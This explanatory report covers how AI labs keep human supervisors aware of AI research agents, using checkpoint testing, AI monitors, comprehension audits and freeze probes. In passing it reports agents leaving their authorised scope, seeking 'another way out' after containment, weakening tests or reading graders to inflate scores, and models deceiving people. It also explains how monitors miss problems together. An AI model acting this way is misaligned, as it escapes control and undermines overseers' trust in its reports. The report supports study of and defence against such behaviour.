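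Supervisors can watch for earlier evidence of the loop. One sign would be AI making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, which METR found it could not yet do. Another would be a fall in the time between an agent's idea and a merged change, provided that people had not just stopped reading the changes. Anthropic's automation index rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If it kept rising at that rate, Claude would lead half of the work by January 2027, but the rate could change.

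METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months. It also says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, which is a reason for a supervisor to plan for research that hits a bottleneck as well as research that doesn't.

### Checkpoints and delays

Laboratories can test saved checkpoints of a model during training. These tests give a supervisor a later but more reliable forecast than a scaling law does, because they measure the partly trained model itself. The faster the model's abilities grow, the more often she has to test it.

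In METR's data, which Globaia uses, the length of task that agents can complete half the time has doubled about every 129 days. At that rate it grows by 25% in six weeks. A laboratory that tests every six weeks and starts preparing safeguards once a model comes within 30% of a threshold should therefore get some warning. If the pace doubles, the growth in six weeks is 57%, so a model can be below the warning line at one test and past the threshold at the next. The laboratory would have to test about every three weeks to keep the same protection.

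Delays can also allow time for testing. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

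The objection is fair about public assurance, but the 14 days could still be useful to the company's own supervisors if somebody has listed what they need to learn in that time. They would want to know what the new model does with its predecessor's permissions and whether the monitors still catch its mistakes. Two weeks is a short time to find rare behaviour, and the exemption means agents using the new model may be working elsewhere in the laboratory from the first day.

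Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's plans include what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical development activity and uses AI to look for threats from people and AI systems. Recording alone would not remove the risk, raised in the filing, that some processes become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control".

### Foreseeing a property and discovering it

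Anthropic also admits in its filing that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A company that discovers a capability after deployment can only withdraw or repair the model. If it discovers the capability after training but before release, it can withhold the model. If it foresees the capability before training, it can still change the training recipe or secure the computers first.

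OpenAI's decisions about GPT-6 Astra rested partly on foresight and partly on discovery. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra would reach Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began releasing the model but restricted the most powerful cyber abilities to a small group.

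The August statement came 25 days before the designation, early enough to affect the release and some of the work inside the company, so the threshold was useful in that respect. But staff were already using the model, so OpenAI was assessing an existing system more than predicting a future one. "Cannot rule out" is also a weak forecast because it is as true of a 5% chance as of a 95% one, and a security team deciding how many people to move onto Astra would have needed to know which it was.

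According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI abandoned a planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The tests protected the public from a model that might have overstepped, but they came too late to save the cost of training it or to prevent anything it might have done inside the company beforehand.

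After the summer's incidents, OpenAI had some reason to expect this. A useful forecast before work began on GPT-6.1 Astra might have been that the model would leave its scope in more than 2% of long tasks unless the company changed the training. Tests on an early checkpoint could have shown whether that was right while there was still time to change the training. OpenAI does not appear to have published any such forecast, so outsiders can't tell whether its supervisors were surprised by the result or had expected it and gone ahead.

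## Can AI monitors and summaries give supervisors the awareness they need?

No research lead can read everything that 40 agents produce, so most of what she knows about their work will come from software. Monitors flag some of the work, and other tools summarise the rest. Many of these tools are AI models. They can greatly extend what she perceives, but it is less clear that they can give her comprehension or projection.

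### The case for relying on tools

A laboratory can record far more of an AI agent's work than of a human colleague's, including its activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally. Chan and colleagues list such records and continuous monitoring among the ways automation could narrow the oversight gap. They also expect automated research to speed up the development of oversight tools, which might check work better or more cheaply than people do.

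They draw an analogy with programming languages. A programmer using a high-level language never sees most of the machine's instructions, but can write more complex software that still does roughly what she intended. A supervisor working from good summaries might likewise direct more research than she could follow line by line.

A software monitor can also read all 200 runs as they happen, while the lead would need 50 hours a week to look at them carefully. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on AI agents to analyse transcripts, at about $300 per transcript. At that price, 200 runs would cost $60,000 a week, but routine runs are usually much shorter and should cost less.

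A tool can also write different summaries of the same runs for different decisions. Before a merge, the lead might read that agents tried 12 versions of partial credit, that the best gained 1.1 points, and that three repeats on unused problems gained only 0.3 on average. The security team might read which files and outside addresses those agents opened.

Automated code review provides some evidence that AI reviewers find problems people miss. Anthropic tested its automated Claude reviewer on old code and found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service, before they reached users. Skilled engineers had written that code, and the bugs had got past whatever checks the company used at the time.

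The result doesn't show how many correct changes the reviewer would have flagged. It also concerns a product, where a bug eventually makes something fail. In research, the code can work exactly as written and still test the wrong thing. A grader that rewards long answers may contain no bug, so a reviewer can pass it unless somebody has specified that length shouldn't count.

### What a supervisor can't see in a summary

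Chan and colleagues note that compilers, which translate high-level code into machine instructions, rarely contain bugs, though the bugs they do have can cause subtle problems. AI summaries have no comparable record of reliability. They also have to leave out most of the original to be useful, whereas a compiler must preserve the meaning of the programmer's code.

A summary can be accurate and still mislead. "Partial credit gained 1.1 points, the best result this week" is true of run 137 but leaves out that agents tried 200 changes. The sentence also gives the lead no reason to ask how many they tried.

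Even a small risk of omission adds up over many summaries. Suppose a supervisor reads 15 decision summaries a week, and each has an independent 5% chance of omitting a fact that would have changed her decision. The chance that at least one summary omits such a fact is 54% (1 − 0.95^15).

A lack of alerts is just as hard to interpret. Suppose one week in five contains a serious problem, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of these problems, the chance that a week without alerts contains one is about 2.4% (0.02 ÷ 0.82). If it catches only half, the chance is about 11%, and if it has stopped working, the chance is still 20%. The lead sees the same empty screen in all three cases, so she needs separate evidence of what share of problems the monitor catches.

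### Two monitors that miss the same problem

Adding a second monitor seems an obvious remedy. Its value depends on what it does with the problems that the first one missed:

chance both miss = chance the first misses × chance the second misses what the first missed

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of problems. If their errors are independent, together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If the second misses half of what the first missed, together they miss 5% (0.1 × 0.5). If they miss exactly the same problems, together they miss 10% (0.1 × 1), and the second adds nothing. In all three cases, each monitor has the same score when tested alone.

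Anthropic's test of its code reviewer gives a rough idea of where real checks fall. The reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of bugs that had already escaped the engineers. If the earlier checks missed 10% of all such bugs, adding the reviewer would have cut this to about 6.7%, which is a real improvement but far from 1%. Bugs that cause incidents may be unusually hard to find, so the reviewer might help more with ordinary ones. It might help less when Claude wrote the code, because the writer and reviewer could share a misunderstanding.

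Using models from two companies might make shared errors less likely, but both would still miss an action that the log didn't record. Both could also be given the same instruction that defines a problem too narrowly. Comparing the job list with billing records may therefore help more than asking a third model to read the same log.

A laboratory can measure the overlap only by testing the second monitor on problems the first has missed. If it collects 100 known problems and the first monitor misses ten, only those ten can be used for this test. Even if the second monitor catches all ten, its true miss rate on such problems could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and the pair would then miss about 2.6% of all problems. The laboratory would need a much larger collection to show that the pair misses only about 1%.

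The same calculation applies to a person who checks a monitor's work. A lead who reads only the monitor's summary will probably miss whatever the monitor missed, so her approval adds little protection.

### Why people lose track of reliable automation

Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware of what a system is doing, and less able to take over, as it becomes more capable and reliable. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), published while Endsley was the service's chief scientist, gives three causes. Displays often show too little about the system's state. People are poor at watching for rare events, and their vigilance can decline after as little as 30 minutes. They also process information more passively when monitoring a task than when doing it.

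More reliable agents also give a supervisor fewer errors to learn from. If one run in ten contains a mistake, a supervisor who reads 20 runs a week will see about two mistakes a week. If the rate falls to one in 1,000, she will see about one a year and get almost no practice at recognising them.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published the broadest test of this trade-off, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Even their critics Jamieson and Skraaning call the selection criteria reasonable. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did, then checked whether people's results rose or fell with that ranking. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1.

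| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people have to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The effect on awareness was uneven and only just statistically significant. Five of the 11 experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The method counted only whether a difference was significant, not how large it was. Most experiments used students as participants.

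The pattern was stronger in six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Tau rose to +0.68 for normal performance and fell to −0.90 for taking over, though very few of the six appear to have tested a takeover. A likely explanation is that people remember and understand a situation better when they have to choose what to do. This suggests that a research lead takes less risk with a tool that sorts and compares results than with one that recommends a merge.

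Critics doubt that the trade-off applies to complex jobs. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested for it with expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment wasn't a fair test. The "lumberjack effect" is their name for the trade-off, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks can't reliably predict how people will perform in complex systems. If they are right, the case for expecting supervisors in a laboratory to lose awareness is weaker, but so is any reassurance drawn from simple experiments.

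The effect may also depend on what people do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that automation reduced drivers' awareness, compared with manual driving, when they turned to other tasks. A research lead will nearly always have other tasks, since freeing her time is one of the main reasons to use agents.

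### When the tool gives advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. According to the U.S. Air Force report, people combine a system's recommendation with what they already know, so a faulty recommendation makes a mistake more likely. Decisions can also take longer, because the advice is one more thing to consider. An imperfect aid may therefore not make people's decisions any faster or more accurate.

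According to the report, tools work much better when they criticise a decision after the person has made it, because the advice then can't influence her first judgement. The report gives no effect sizes for either claim. A laboratory could still adopt this order with little effort. The lead would look at the evidence, write "merge" or "don't merge" with a reason, and only then see the AI's objections. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar order. It would protect her judgement less if an AI had already chosen the evidence she looked at.

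### Do transparent agents improve awareness?

The experiments described earlier, with robots and unmanned vehicles, mostly supported the idea that showing people more of what automation is doing helps them keep track of it, but the wider evidence is mixed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 experiments. Of the nine that measured awareness, some found that transparency improved it and others found no effect. Rajabiyazdi combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

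*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a nuclear plant simulator. The first two made the automation of individual components more visible, which helped the crews perform better. According to the review, awareness improved only in the second, where the crews learned why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

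In the third experiment, an agent carried out procedures across the whole plant, and extra displays showed its past and current activities. Awareness did not improve. The review also reports that crews with those displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often. This may be because they watched the agent instead of the plant. A research lead could make the same mistake by studying a tidy account of what her agents did instead of checking what the model had learned.

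Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) found in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* that transparency can reduce awareness. They had 24 US Army aviators do several tasks at once, with software taking over some of the work when their load became too high. Each aviator used displays that showed the automation's state and reasons and displays that did not. The fuller displays increased workload (η² = 0.35), and the plainer ones led to better comprehension and projection (η² = 0.29). The type of display accounted for a large share of the variation in these results, but the group was small.

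Who started the automation mattered more for comprehension. Aviators understood the situation better when they chose to hand over a task than when the software took it (η² = 0.58). Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with explanations at particular moments or on request. This supports giving a research lead a short decision summary with links to the full record, and it gives some reason to let her choose which decisions to delegate.

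### How closely do these tasks resemble research?

The people in these experiments usually had seconds or minutes to act, and the experimenters knew the right answer. A research lead often has days, can ask questions and can repeat an experiment. Time pressure may explain part of the aviators' trouble with fuller displays, so a research lead may have less trouble with them.

She also doesn't take over the way a pilot does. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take control. A lead can't take over 200 experiments by hand, however much time she has. She can pause them, reject a result or ask for another test, so losing manual skill matters less for her than failing to notice that something needs attention.

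In other ways her job is harder. A plant has a known safe state and written procedures, while an experiment may be worth running because nobody knows what it will show. *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency* (2023) also warns that more agents per person can overload people and lead to mistakes, though most studies involved at most a few agents.

Another difference is that the participants in 12 of the 17 transparency experiments (71%) were not experts in the task. Saghafian and colleagues cite a study of remote ship monitoring in which experienced people judged situations better and were less quick to intervene needlessly. Research leads are experts, which should help them, though agents may use methods that are new even to them.

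*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found that the type of task was more strongly associated with awareness than any other factor it examined, which is a good reason not to apply effect sizes measured in cockpits directly to laboratories. The nuclear experiment with the plant-wide agent is probably the closest match, because it combined experts, a complex system and an agent that acted for them. It offers little support for the idea that showing supervisors more of an agent's activity is enough.

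### Sharing awareness across a team

Several people can share the work. If four people each read 50 of the week's 200 runs, each would need 12.5 hours. But some problems are visible only when somebody compares two runs, for example when one agent weakens a test and another benefits from it. The 200 runs form 19,900 possible pairs, and the same person would read both runs in only about 25% of them, while the rest would be split between two readers.

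Software is good at finding links between agents' actions, since it can search all the runs for agents that touched the same file. Somebody still has to recognise what a link means, and people in different roles may interpret it differently. If an agent opened the grader's source code, for example, the security team may see a permitted action that needs no response, while the research lead sees that the agent could have written answers to suit the grader.

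The National Academies committee recommends displays that show people how information affects other roles, with filters so that they see this only when they need it. It also describes shared situation awareness, in which team members have the same understanding of what their jobs have in common. For example, the security team and the lead both need to know that the agent had read the grader before its score rose, even though they don't need to know all the same facts.

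People often learn about each other's work informally, and AI agents may reduce the opportunities to do so. One employee quoted by Anthropic said that small favours between colleagues, such as help with a script, each created "a little mutual awareness". Claude can help faster, but the colleague who would have helped no longer hears about the script. A laboratory may have to replace some of these exchanges with short meetings where people describe what surprised them that week.

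The person who makes the decision still needs to know any fact that could reverse it, and what that fact means for the decision. She also needs to know which doubts are unresolved, who holds them, and what nobody has checked. In the grader example, "The agent read the grader on Tuesday, its score rose on Wednesday, and nobody has regraded the answers" would let her postpone the merge and order the regrading, but "Security review complete" would not be enough.

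### What to leave to tools

A tool can meet a requirement alone if the answer is clear-cut, the records are complete and it would be obvious if the tool failed. Counting variants meets these conditions better than explaining why an agent preferred one. If a tool has to interpret an agent's work, somebody should check part of the original record. The supervisor needs to understand for herself what the laboratory wants and what would justify a decision.

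| What the supervisor needs to know | What can supply it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which runs exist, and their cost, code version and permissions | Tools alone | Ordinary software can compare separate records and report mismatches |
| How many variants agents tried, and whether chance could explain the best score | Tools alone | The calculation has a definite answer once the count is complete |
| Whether an agent went outside its task | Tools, with a person reading flagged runs and some others | The monitor may not recognise a new kind of problem |
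| Why an agent chose an experiment, and how well it tested the alternatives | Tools, with a person checking the original reasoning and results | A summary may repeat the agent's mistaken account |
| Whether high-scoring answers are really good | A person reading a sample of answers | The grader and the monitor may make the same error |
| Whether the score measures what the laboratory wants | The supervisor's own understanding | Someone has to compare the score with an aim that may not be written down |
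| What result would change the decision | The supervisor's own understanding | Without it, she can't tell which missing fact matters |
| What the research is likely to produce, and whether to continue | The supervisor's own understanding, helped by forecasts | She has to weigh an uncertain future against the laboratory's aims |

Under this division, if tools flag 12 runs a week, the lead can read them in three hours at 15 minutes each. She can spend another hour on four randomly chosen runs that drew no alert and two and a half hours on 15 decision records, for a total of 6.5 hours instead of 50.

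The four runs without alerts that she reads each week are too few to catch a single rare problem, but over time she can learn from them how far to trust the monitor. After 50 weeks she will have read 200. If she finds no problems in them, the true share of such runs with a problem she could recognise is probably below 1.5%. With about 188 such runs a week, a rate of 1.5% would still mean almost three missed problems a week, so she would need a larger sample wherever one miss could do serious harm.

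Models may eventually judge research more accurately than the people who supervise them. A lead who overruled such a model might make more mistakes than one who always agreed with it. But she would first need evidence, from a source other than the model itself, that it was better at this kind of decision. Even a model with excellent scientific judgement could pursue the wrong aim if people had specified the aim badly. To notice that, she needs to understand what the research is for and recognise when a successful result doesn't serve that purpose.

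## How could a laboratory show that its supervisors know enough?

A laboratory has to test what its supervisors know, because a person who understood very little of the research could still produce good results and signed approvals. The most detailed proposal for such a test is the comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues published in October 2026. Human factors researchers also have older methods of questioning people while they work, and there are other proposals for measuring oversight without examining anyone.

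### How a comprehension audit works

A comprehension audit resembles a thesis defence. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, and the people responsible for it have to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the laboratory stops releasing anything that depends on that research until they can.

Bodkin and colleagues call the piece of research a contribution, which they define as a meaningful unit of work that somebody is accountable for and that changes the organisation's products or beliefs, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to a training recipe. A contribution can be any size. Suppose the research lead in the invented 40-agent example merges a new answer checker, the program that marks the model's solutions right or wrong. Her agents may have made 300 code changes and run 60 experiments to build it, but it counts as one contribution. Whoever directed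 the work and accepted the result has to answer for all of it.

The process has six stages:

1. Auditors learn the laboratory's systems and methods, much as a new engineer would.
2. They monitor the research, including upcoming releases and signs that people are reading less of what agents produce.
3. They select contributions to audit, some at random and some because they look risky.
4. They prepare for the audit, hold the meeting and grade the answers.
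5. The laboratory responds to the findings, and the team may appeal to an audit review board.
6. Auditors and the board look for trends across audits and revise the grading rules.

The auditors prepare without telling the team. They read the code, results and decision records, and may use AI to learn about the work as long as they themselves understand it well enough to run the meeting. If they find little risk or good evidence that the team understands the work, they can drop the audit, unless they chose the contribution at random. Otherwise they notify the team and schedule a meeting too soon for anyone to learn the material from scratch. Bodkin and colleagues don't specify how many days' notice this means. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold until it does.

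The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors may use software, including AI assistants, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The audit tests what they understood when they did the work, so they must disclose anything they learned later. Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work.

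Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the value of follow-up questions with a fictional case, which a Claude model drafted and they edited. A team has built software that runs many training experiments and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team lead explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead says the software leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds the software fills in the run's missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could rank first. Nobody present knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, even though people had reviewed every code change and the automated tests had passed.

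The auditors can give three grades. A pass means the team's understanding was at least acceptable in everything the auditors examined, though small gaps may remain. A conditional pass means the team has a gap in a less critical area, or one caused by a colleague who has left, and must close it by a deadline. A failure means the team lacked a significant piece of knowledge about something important, or gave generally weak answers about it.

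After a failure, the laboratory has to pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use. If the lead's team failed on the answer checker, the laboratory couldn't release a model trained with it until the auditors had confirmed that the team had closed the gap. An appeal doesn't lift the pause. After repeated failures, or one in a critical system, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory has to withdraw the affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues know of no existing safety framework that ties such precautions to whether the responsible people understand what they are building.

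### Which levels the audit tests

The audit requires contributors to have a deep understanding of what they built and how, and to know their results well. Their understanding of the model's inner workings can be limited, because nobody in the field can fully explain them. The table applies these three standards to the answer checker and adds the level of situation awareness that each topic mainly tests.

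| Topic | Depth required | Example question | Level mainly tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design | Deep | What are the checker's main parts, and why did you build it this way? | Perception and comprehension |
| Behaviour of the software | Deep | What does it do with a blank answer? | Comprehension, with a little projection |
| Process | Deep | Why did you choose this checker over the alternatives? | Comprehension |
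| Key findings | Familiarity | How much did scores change, and how did you measure it? | Perception and comprehension |
| Analysis of results | Familiarity | Which results looked odd, and what did you do about them? | Comprehension |
| Model internals and root causes | Limited | Why did the model start writing longer solutions? | None, since contributors needn't know |

The audit covers comprehension best. It tests perception of only one contribution, so the lead could explain the checker perfectly without knowing that an agent had started an unlisted experiment with it that morning. The audit barely tests projection. Contributors have to know how their code might fail, but no topic covers what sort of model the recipe will produce or how agents will respond to a new restriction. The people who rebuilt OpenAI's server in July might have passed an audit on the repair without foreseeing that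 the agents would look for another way out.

The standard is also lower for results than for code. Errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures if contributors can reason about them once an auditor points them out. Suppose the lead had believed the 1.1-point gain from partial credit because she forgot that it was the best of 200. She could still pass if she saw the problem when an auditor raised it. Bodkin and colleagues chose this rule so that a failure would clearly indicate lost understanding and teams would have less reason to hide their mistakes. However, the rule also allows a team to pass an audit on a change that doesn't work.

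Auditors could cover more of projection by asking for forecasts that contributors wrote down before the work began, and comparing them with what happened.

### How many audits would find a problem?

Suppose that a share p of all contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution then passes with probability 1 − p. If the audits are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one failure is:

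1 − (1 − p)^n

At a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits all pass about 9.8% of the time (0.9^22), so they find at least one failure about 90.2% of the time. With 21 audits the chance is 89.1%, which makes 22 the smallest number that reaches 90%. The formula reproduces all nine figures in the table that Bodkin and colleagues published:

| Failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
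|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that auditors choose at random and recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, 22 audits at a 10% failure rate have about a 68% chance of finding at least one. The calculation also assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but a team that has stopped reading its agents' code on one project has probably stopped on the next. If the 22 audits cover two contributions from each of 11 teams, and both contributions from a team always get the same grade, the laboratory has about a 69% chance of finding a failure, the same as with 11 independent audits.

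Random audits, like the lead's random samples of runs, are mainly meant to detect widespread problems, and they are worse at detecting rare ones. If 1% of contributions would fail, 22 audits have only about a 20% chance of finding one. Even if all 22 pass, the true failure rate could be nearly 13% (at 95% confidence). Auditors should therefore also check work that seems likely to have problems, such as that of a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have fallen. They have to report those audits separately, because only the random ones can be used to estimate how common failures are.

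### What a trial would cost

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier laboratory, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the grading rules need refinement. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits in which a failure would not stop any release. The pilot would take two outside auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours between them. With four staff at each 90-minute meeting, it would also take 132 hours of staff time (22 × 4 × 1.5), or about 150 with follow-up. The estimate excludes onboarding and setting up access.

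Each audit would therefore take about 45 hours of auditors' time and seven hours of staff time. A laboratory could easily spare the staff hours but would have more trouble finding outsiders who understand frontier research well enough to question the people doing it.

One aim of the pilot is for two auditors who grade separately to agree on at least 90% of topics. If most teams pass, the auditors could meet this target by chance. Two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²).

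Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a run of passed audits would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that staff understand their work or that the auditors can't find the gaps. A laboratory could help settle this by asking a few engineers to spend an evening studying a contribution they had no part in and then be audited on it. If auditors who didn't know the team's history passed these engineers, the audit would be too easy.

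### Questioning supervisors during the work

To learn what a supervisor knows while experiments are running, a laboratory could adapt the freeze probe, in which testers pause a simulation to question the participant. Endsley uses this method to measure awareness separately from performance, and in 1988 she introduced its best-known form, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, explain that the testers stop the simulation at random moments, hide its displays and base their questions on a goal-directed task analysis. More correct answers indicate better awareness.

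A related method, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), leaves the simulation running. The operator sees that a question is waiting and accepts it at a quiet moment, and the testers measure how long the operator takes to answer correctly. Green and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found both methods reliable and about equally good at predicting performance.

Supervisors' own ratings of how aware they feel are much less useful, though easier to collect. Green and colleagues report that scores on a popular questionnaire of this kind predict performance only weakly and don't predict how well people answer factual questions about their situation. Critics say the questionnaire largely measures workload.

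A laboratory wouldn't have to stop its experiments to use a freeze probe. It could close the lead's dashboard at a random moment on an ordinary working day and ask her three questions without AI help:

| Level | Question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which of your agents gained access to something new in the past 24 hours? | Compare it with the permission and connection logs |
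| Comprehension | Partial credit gained 1.1 points in its first run but 0.3 in the repeats. Why did the gain shrink? | She should mention that the first score was the best of 200, so chance had probably inflated it |
| Projection | If you merge the new answer checker on Friday, what will the score on held-out problems be in two weeks? Give a range you are 80% sure of | Wait two weeks and measure it |

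One forecast is too little evidence to judge her calibration, but over 20 forecasts, about 16 of her ranges should contain the true score. If only ten did, she would almost certainly be overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about three times in 1,000 if the forecasts were independent.

Freeze probes suit research less well than flying. A pilot may have no time to look anything up, but the lead can check a permission in a minute, so she hasn't necessarily failed if she can't remember it. For perception, it may be fairer to leave her dashboard open and time her answers, as in SPAM. If she needed 40 minutes to find out which agents had new access, she would have a problem. Hiding the dashboard makes more sense for comprehension and projection, where the laboratory wants to know what she can work out for herself. Good questions take a lot of preparation.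 Nobody appears to have published a trial of either method with people who supervise AI research.

### Measuring oversight without an exam

A laboratory can gather some evidence during its ordinary work. Chan and colleagues propose that companies conduct a short survey whenever they make a high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run, dividing computing power between teams or deploying a model. The people involved would report whether AI suggested the options, supplied analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that they adopted largely unchanged. They would also rate how crucial the AI's part was and describe how they oversaw it. The company could build these questions into its approval process.

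The survey could help a laboratory decide what to audit first. If staff adopted AI recommendations almost unchanged in three of ten training launches last quarter and in nine of ten this quarter, the laboratory would have good reason to start with the launches. But the answers wouldn't show whether anyone had understood the recommendations or whether the decisions were good. Chan and colleagues also warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

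A company can measure outcomes more directly through retrospectives, in which it checks random samples of AI-produced work for defects and records how serious each one was and how long it went unnoticed. If serious defects become more common or take longer to find, oversight is probably falling behind. Retrospectives can't show what any reviewer understood, and they are slow, since a flaw in an experiment may be discovered long afterwards or never.

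Retrospectives can also mislead if reviewers concentrate on risky work. Suppose people review the 50 riskiest of 200 changes, and five later turn out to have defects (10%), compared with six of the other 150 (4%). Review would seem to increase defects, when the reviewers had taken on the changes that were riskier to begin with.

A laboratory can get an answer sooner by telling an AI system to sabotage research in a sealed copy of its working environment, then measuring how often its oversight catches the attempt. Chan and colleagues call this oversight red-teaming. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the proposal concentrates on automated oversight. A laboratory could extend it to people by recording separately whether the lead noticed, which would fit the view of Mitchell and colleagues that the quality of human oversight should be measured. In these tests the laboratory knows the correct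 answer, which is rare in research. But a lead who catches staged sabotage may still miss an honest mistake in an experiment's design.

### How much understanding is enough?

Chan and colleagues' measures have no pass mark, so a laboratory could watch them worsen without knowing when to act. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* that every supervisory role has a minimum level of understanding, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, below which oversight becomes a formality.

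A person above the threshold can test whether a plausible-looking output is right, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and escalate. Being good at one doesn't make up for being unable to do another. For example, the responders at OpenAI on 27 June traced the network scan to its source but didn't see that they should stop the run.

Lin and colleagues want each institution to write down what people in a role must understand, how to test this without AI, and what would happen if they no longer understood it. For software engineers, the tests include diagnosing a planted bug and tracing the causes of a past incident. It is a warning sign if engineers hand every fault back to the AI. A planted bug would also be useful in an audit, since a lead who talks convincingly about her answer checker might not be able to find a fault in a copy of it.

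The threshold does not yet have a numerical value. Lin and colleagues argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly, because AI hides gaps in people's knowledge until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they don't measure it or give a way to calculate the threshold, so a laboratory would have to choose its own pass mark. Bodkin and colleagues present their audits as a way to apply the principle, using auditors' judgement instead of a number.

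If people in a role can't meet the threshold, Lin and colleagues suggest either changing how they work with the AI (for example, by adding a second reviewer or limiting the AI's autonomy) or moving responsibility to people who can understand enough.

### Objections to testing understanding

An exam on deep learning may seem unfair, since researchers have never fully understood it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that contributors need to explain only what they built, what they did and what they found, which good researchers could do before agents existed. This answers the objection, but it also lets a team pass with no idea why its model has started to deceive people. The standard also depends on how well the industry understands deep learning, so it would fall if every laboratory came to understand its models less well.

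People might also cram before an audit. Short notice and unplanned follow-up questions make this harder, and auditors can fail people whom they suspect of reciting prepared answers. But contributors can sometimes guess what auditors will choose, such as a major release. Dated decision records would be a stronger safeguard because auditors could compare an answer with what the person wrote at the time. It would be a benefit if the possibility of an audit led people to study their agents' work before approving it. Bodkin and colleagues expect some effect of this kind, citing a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked automation more carefully.

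Accountability can also turn into scapegoating. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person is blamed for a system they couldn't control. Bodkin and colleagues try to prevent this by making understanding a shared responsibility, banning disciplinary action over a poor audit, and making a senior executive responsible for fixing a failure. The ban may be hard to maintain when a failure delays an important model and everyone knows whose answer caused it. Lin and colleagues would go further, moving accountability to whoever designed a role that makes understanding impossible. If the lead has 200 runs a week and no time to read them, her managers should be accountable for what she doesn't know.

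Competition could weaken the audits by giving laboratories reasons to choose lenient auditors, narrow the questions or shorten the list of systems they would have to stop after a failed audit. Bodkin and colleagues rely on independent auditors and public reports, and argue that a developer's leaders have their own interest in keeping control of their research. They concede that there are few qualified auditors and few laboratories to audit, and that auditors who depend on a laboratory's goodwill for access may hesitate to fail it. They think the strongest protection would be a law requiring audits of every competitor, especially if laboratories can't choose their auditors.

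A more basic objection is that good outcomes matter more than understanding. If agents' research is reliable and AI reviewers catch the mistakes, a laboratory might delay a useful model only because somebody couldn't explain it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that AI review is enough. They want to keep human oversight until a developer can make a strong, evidence-based case that its systems are safe without it. Lin and colleagues add that good outcomes can hide a loss of understanding, because people need that understanding most when something goes wrong.

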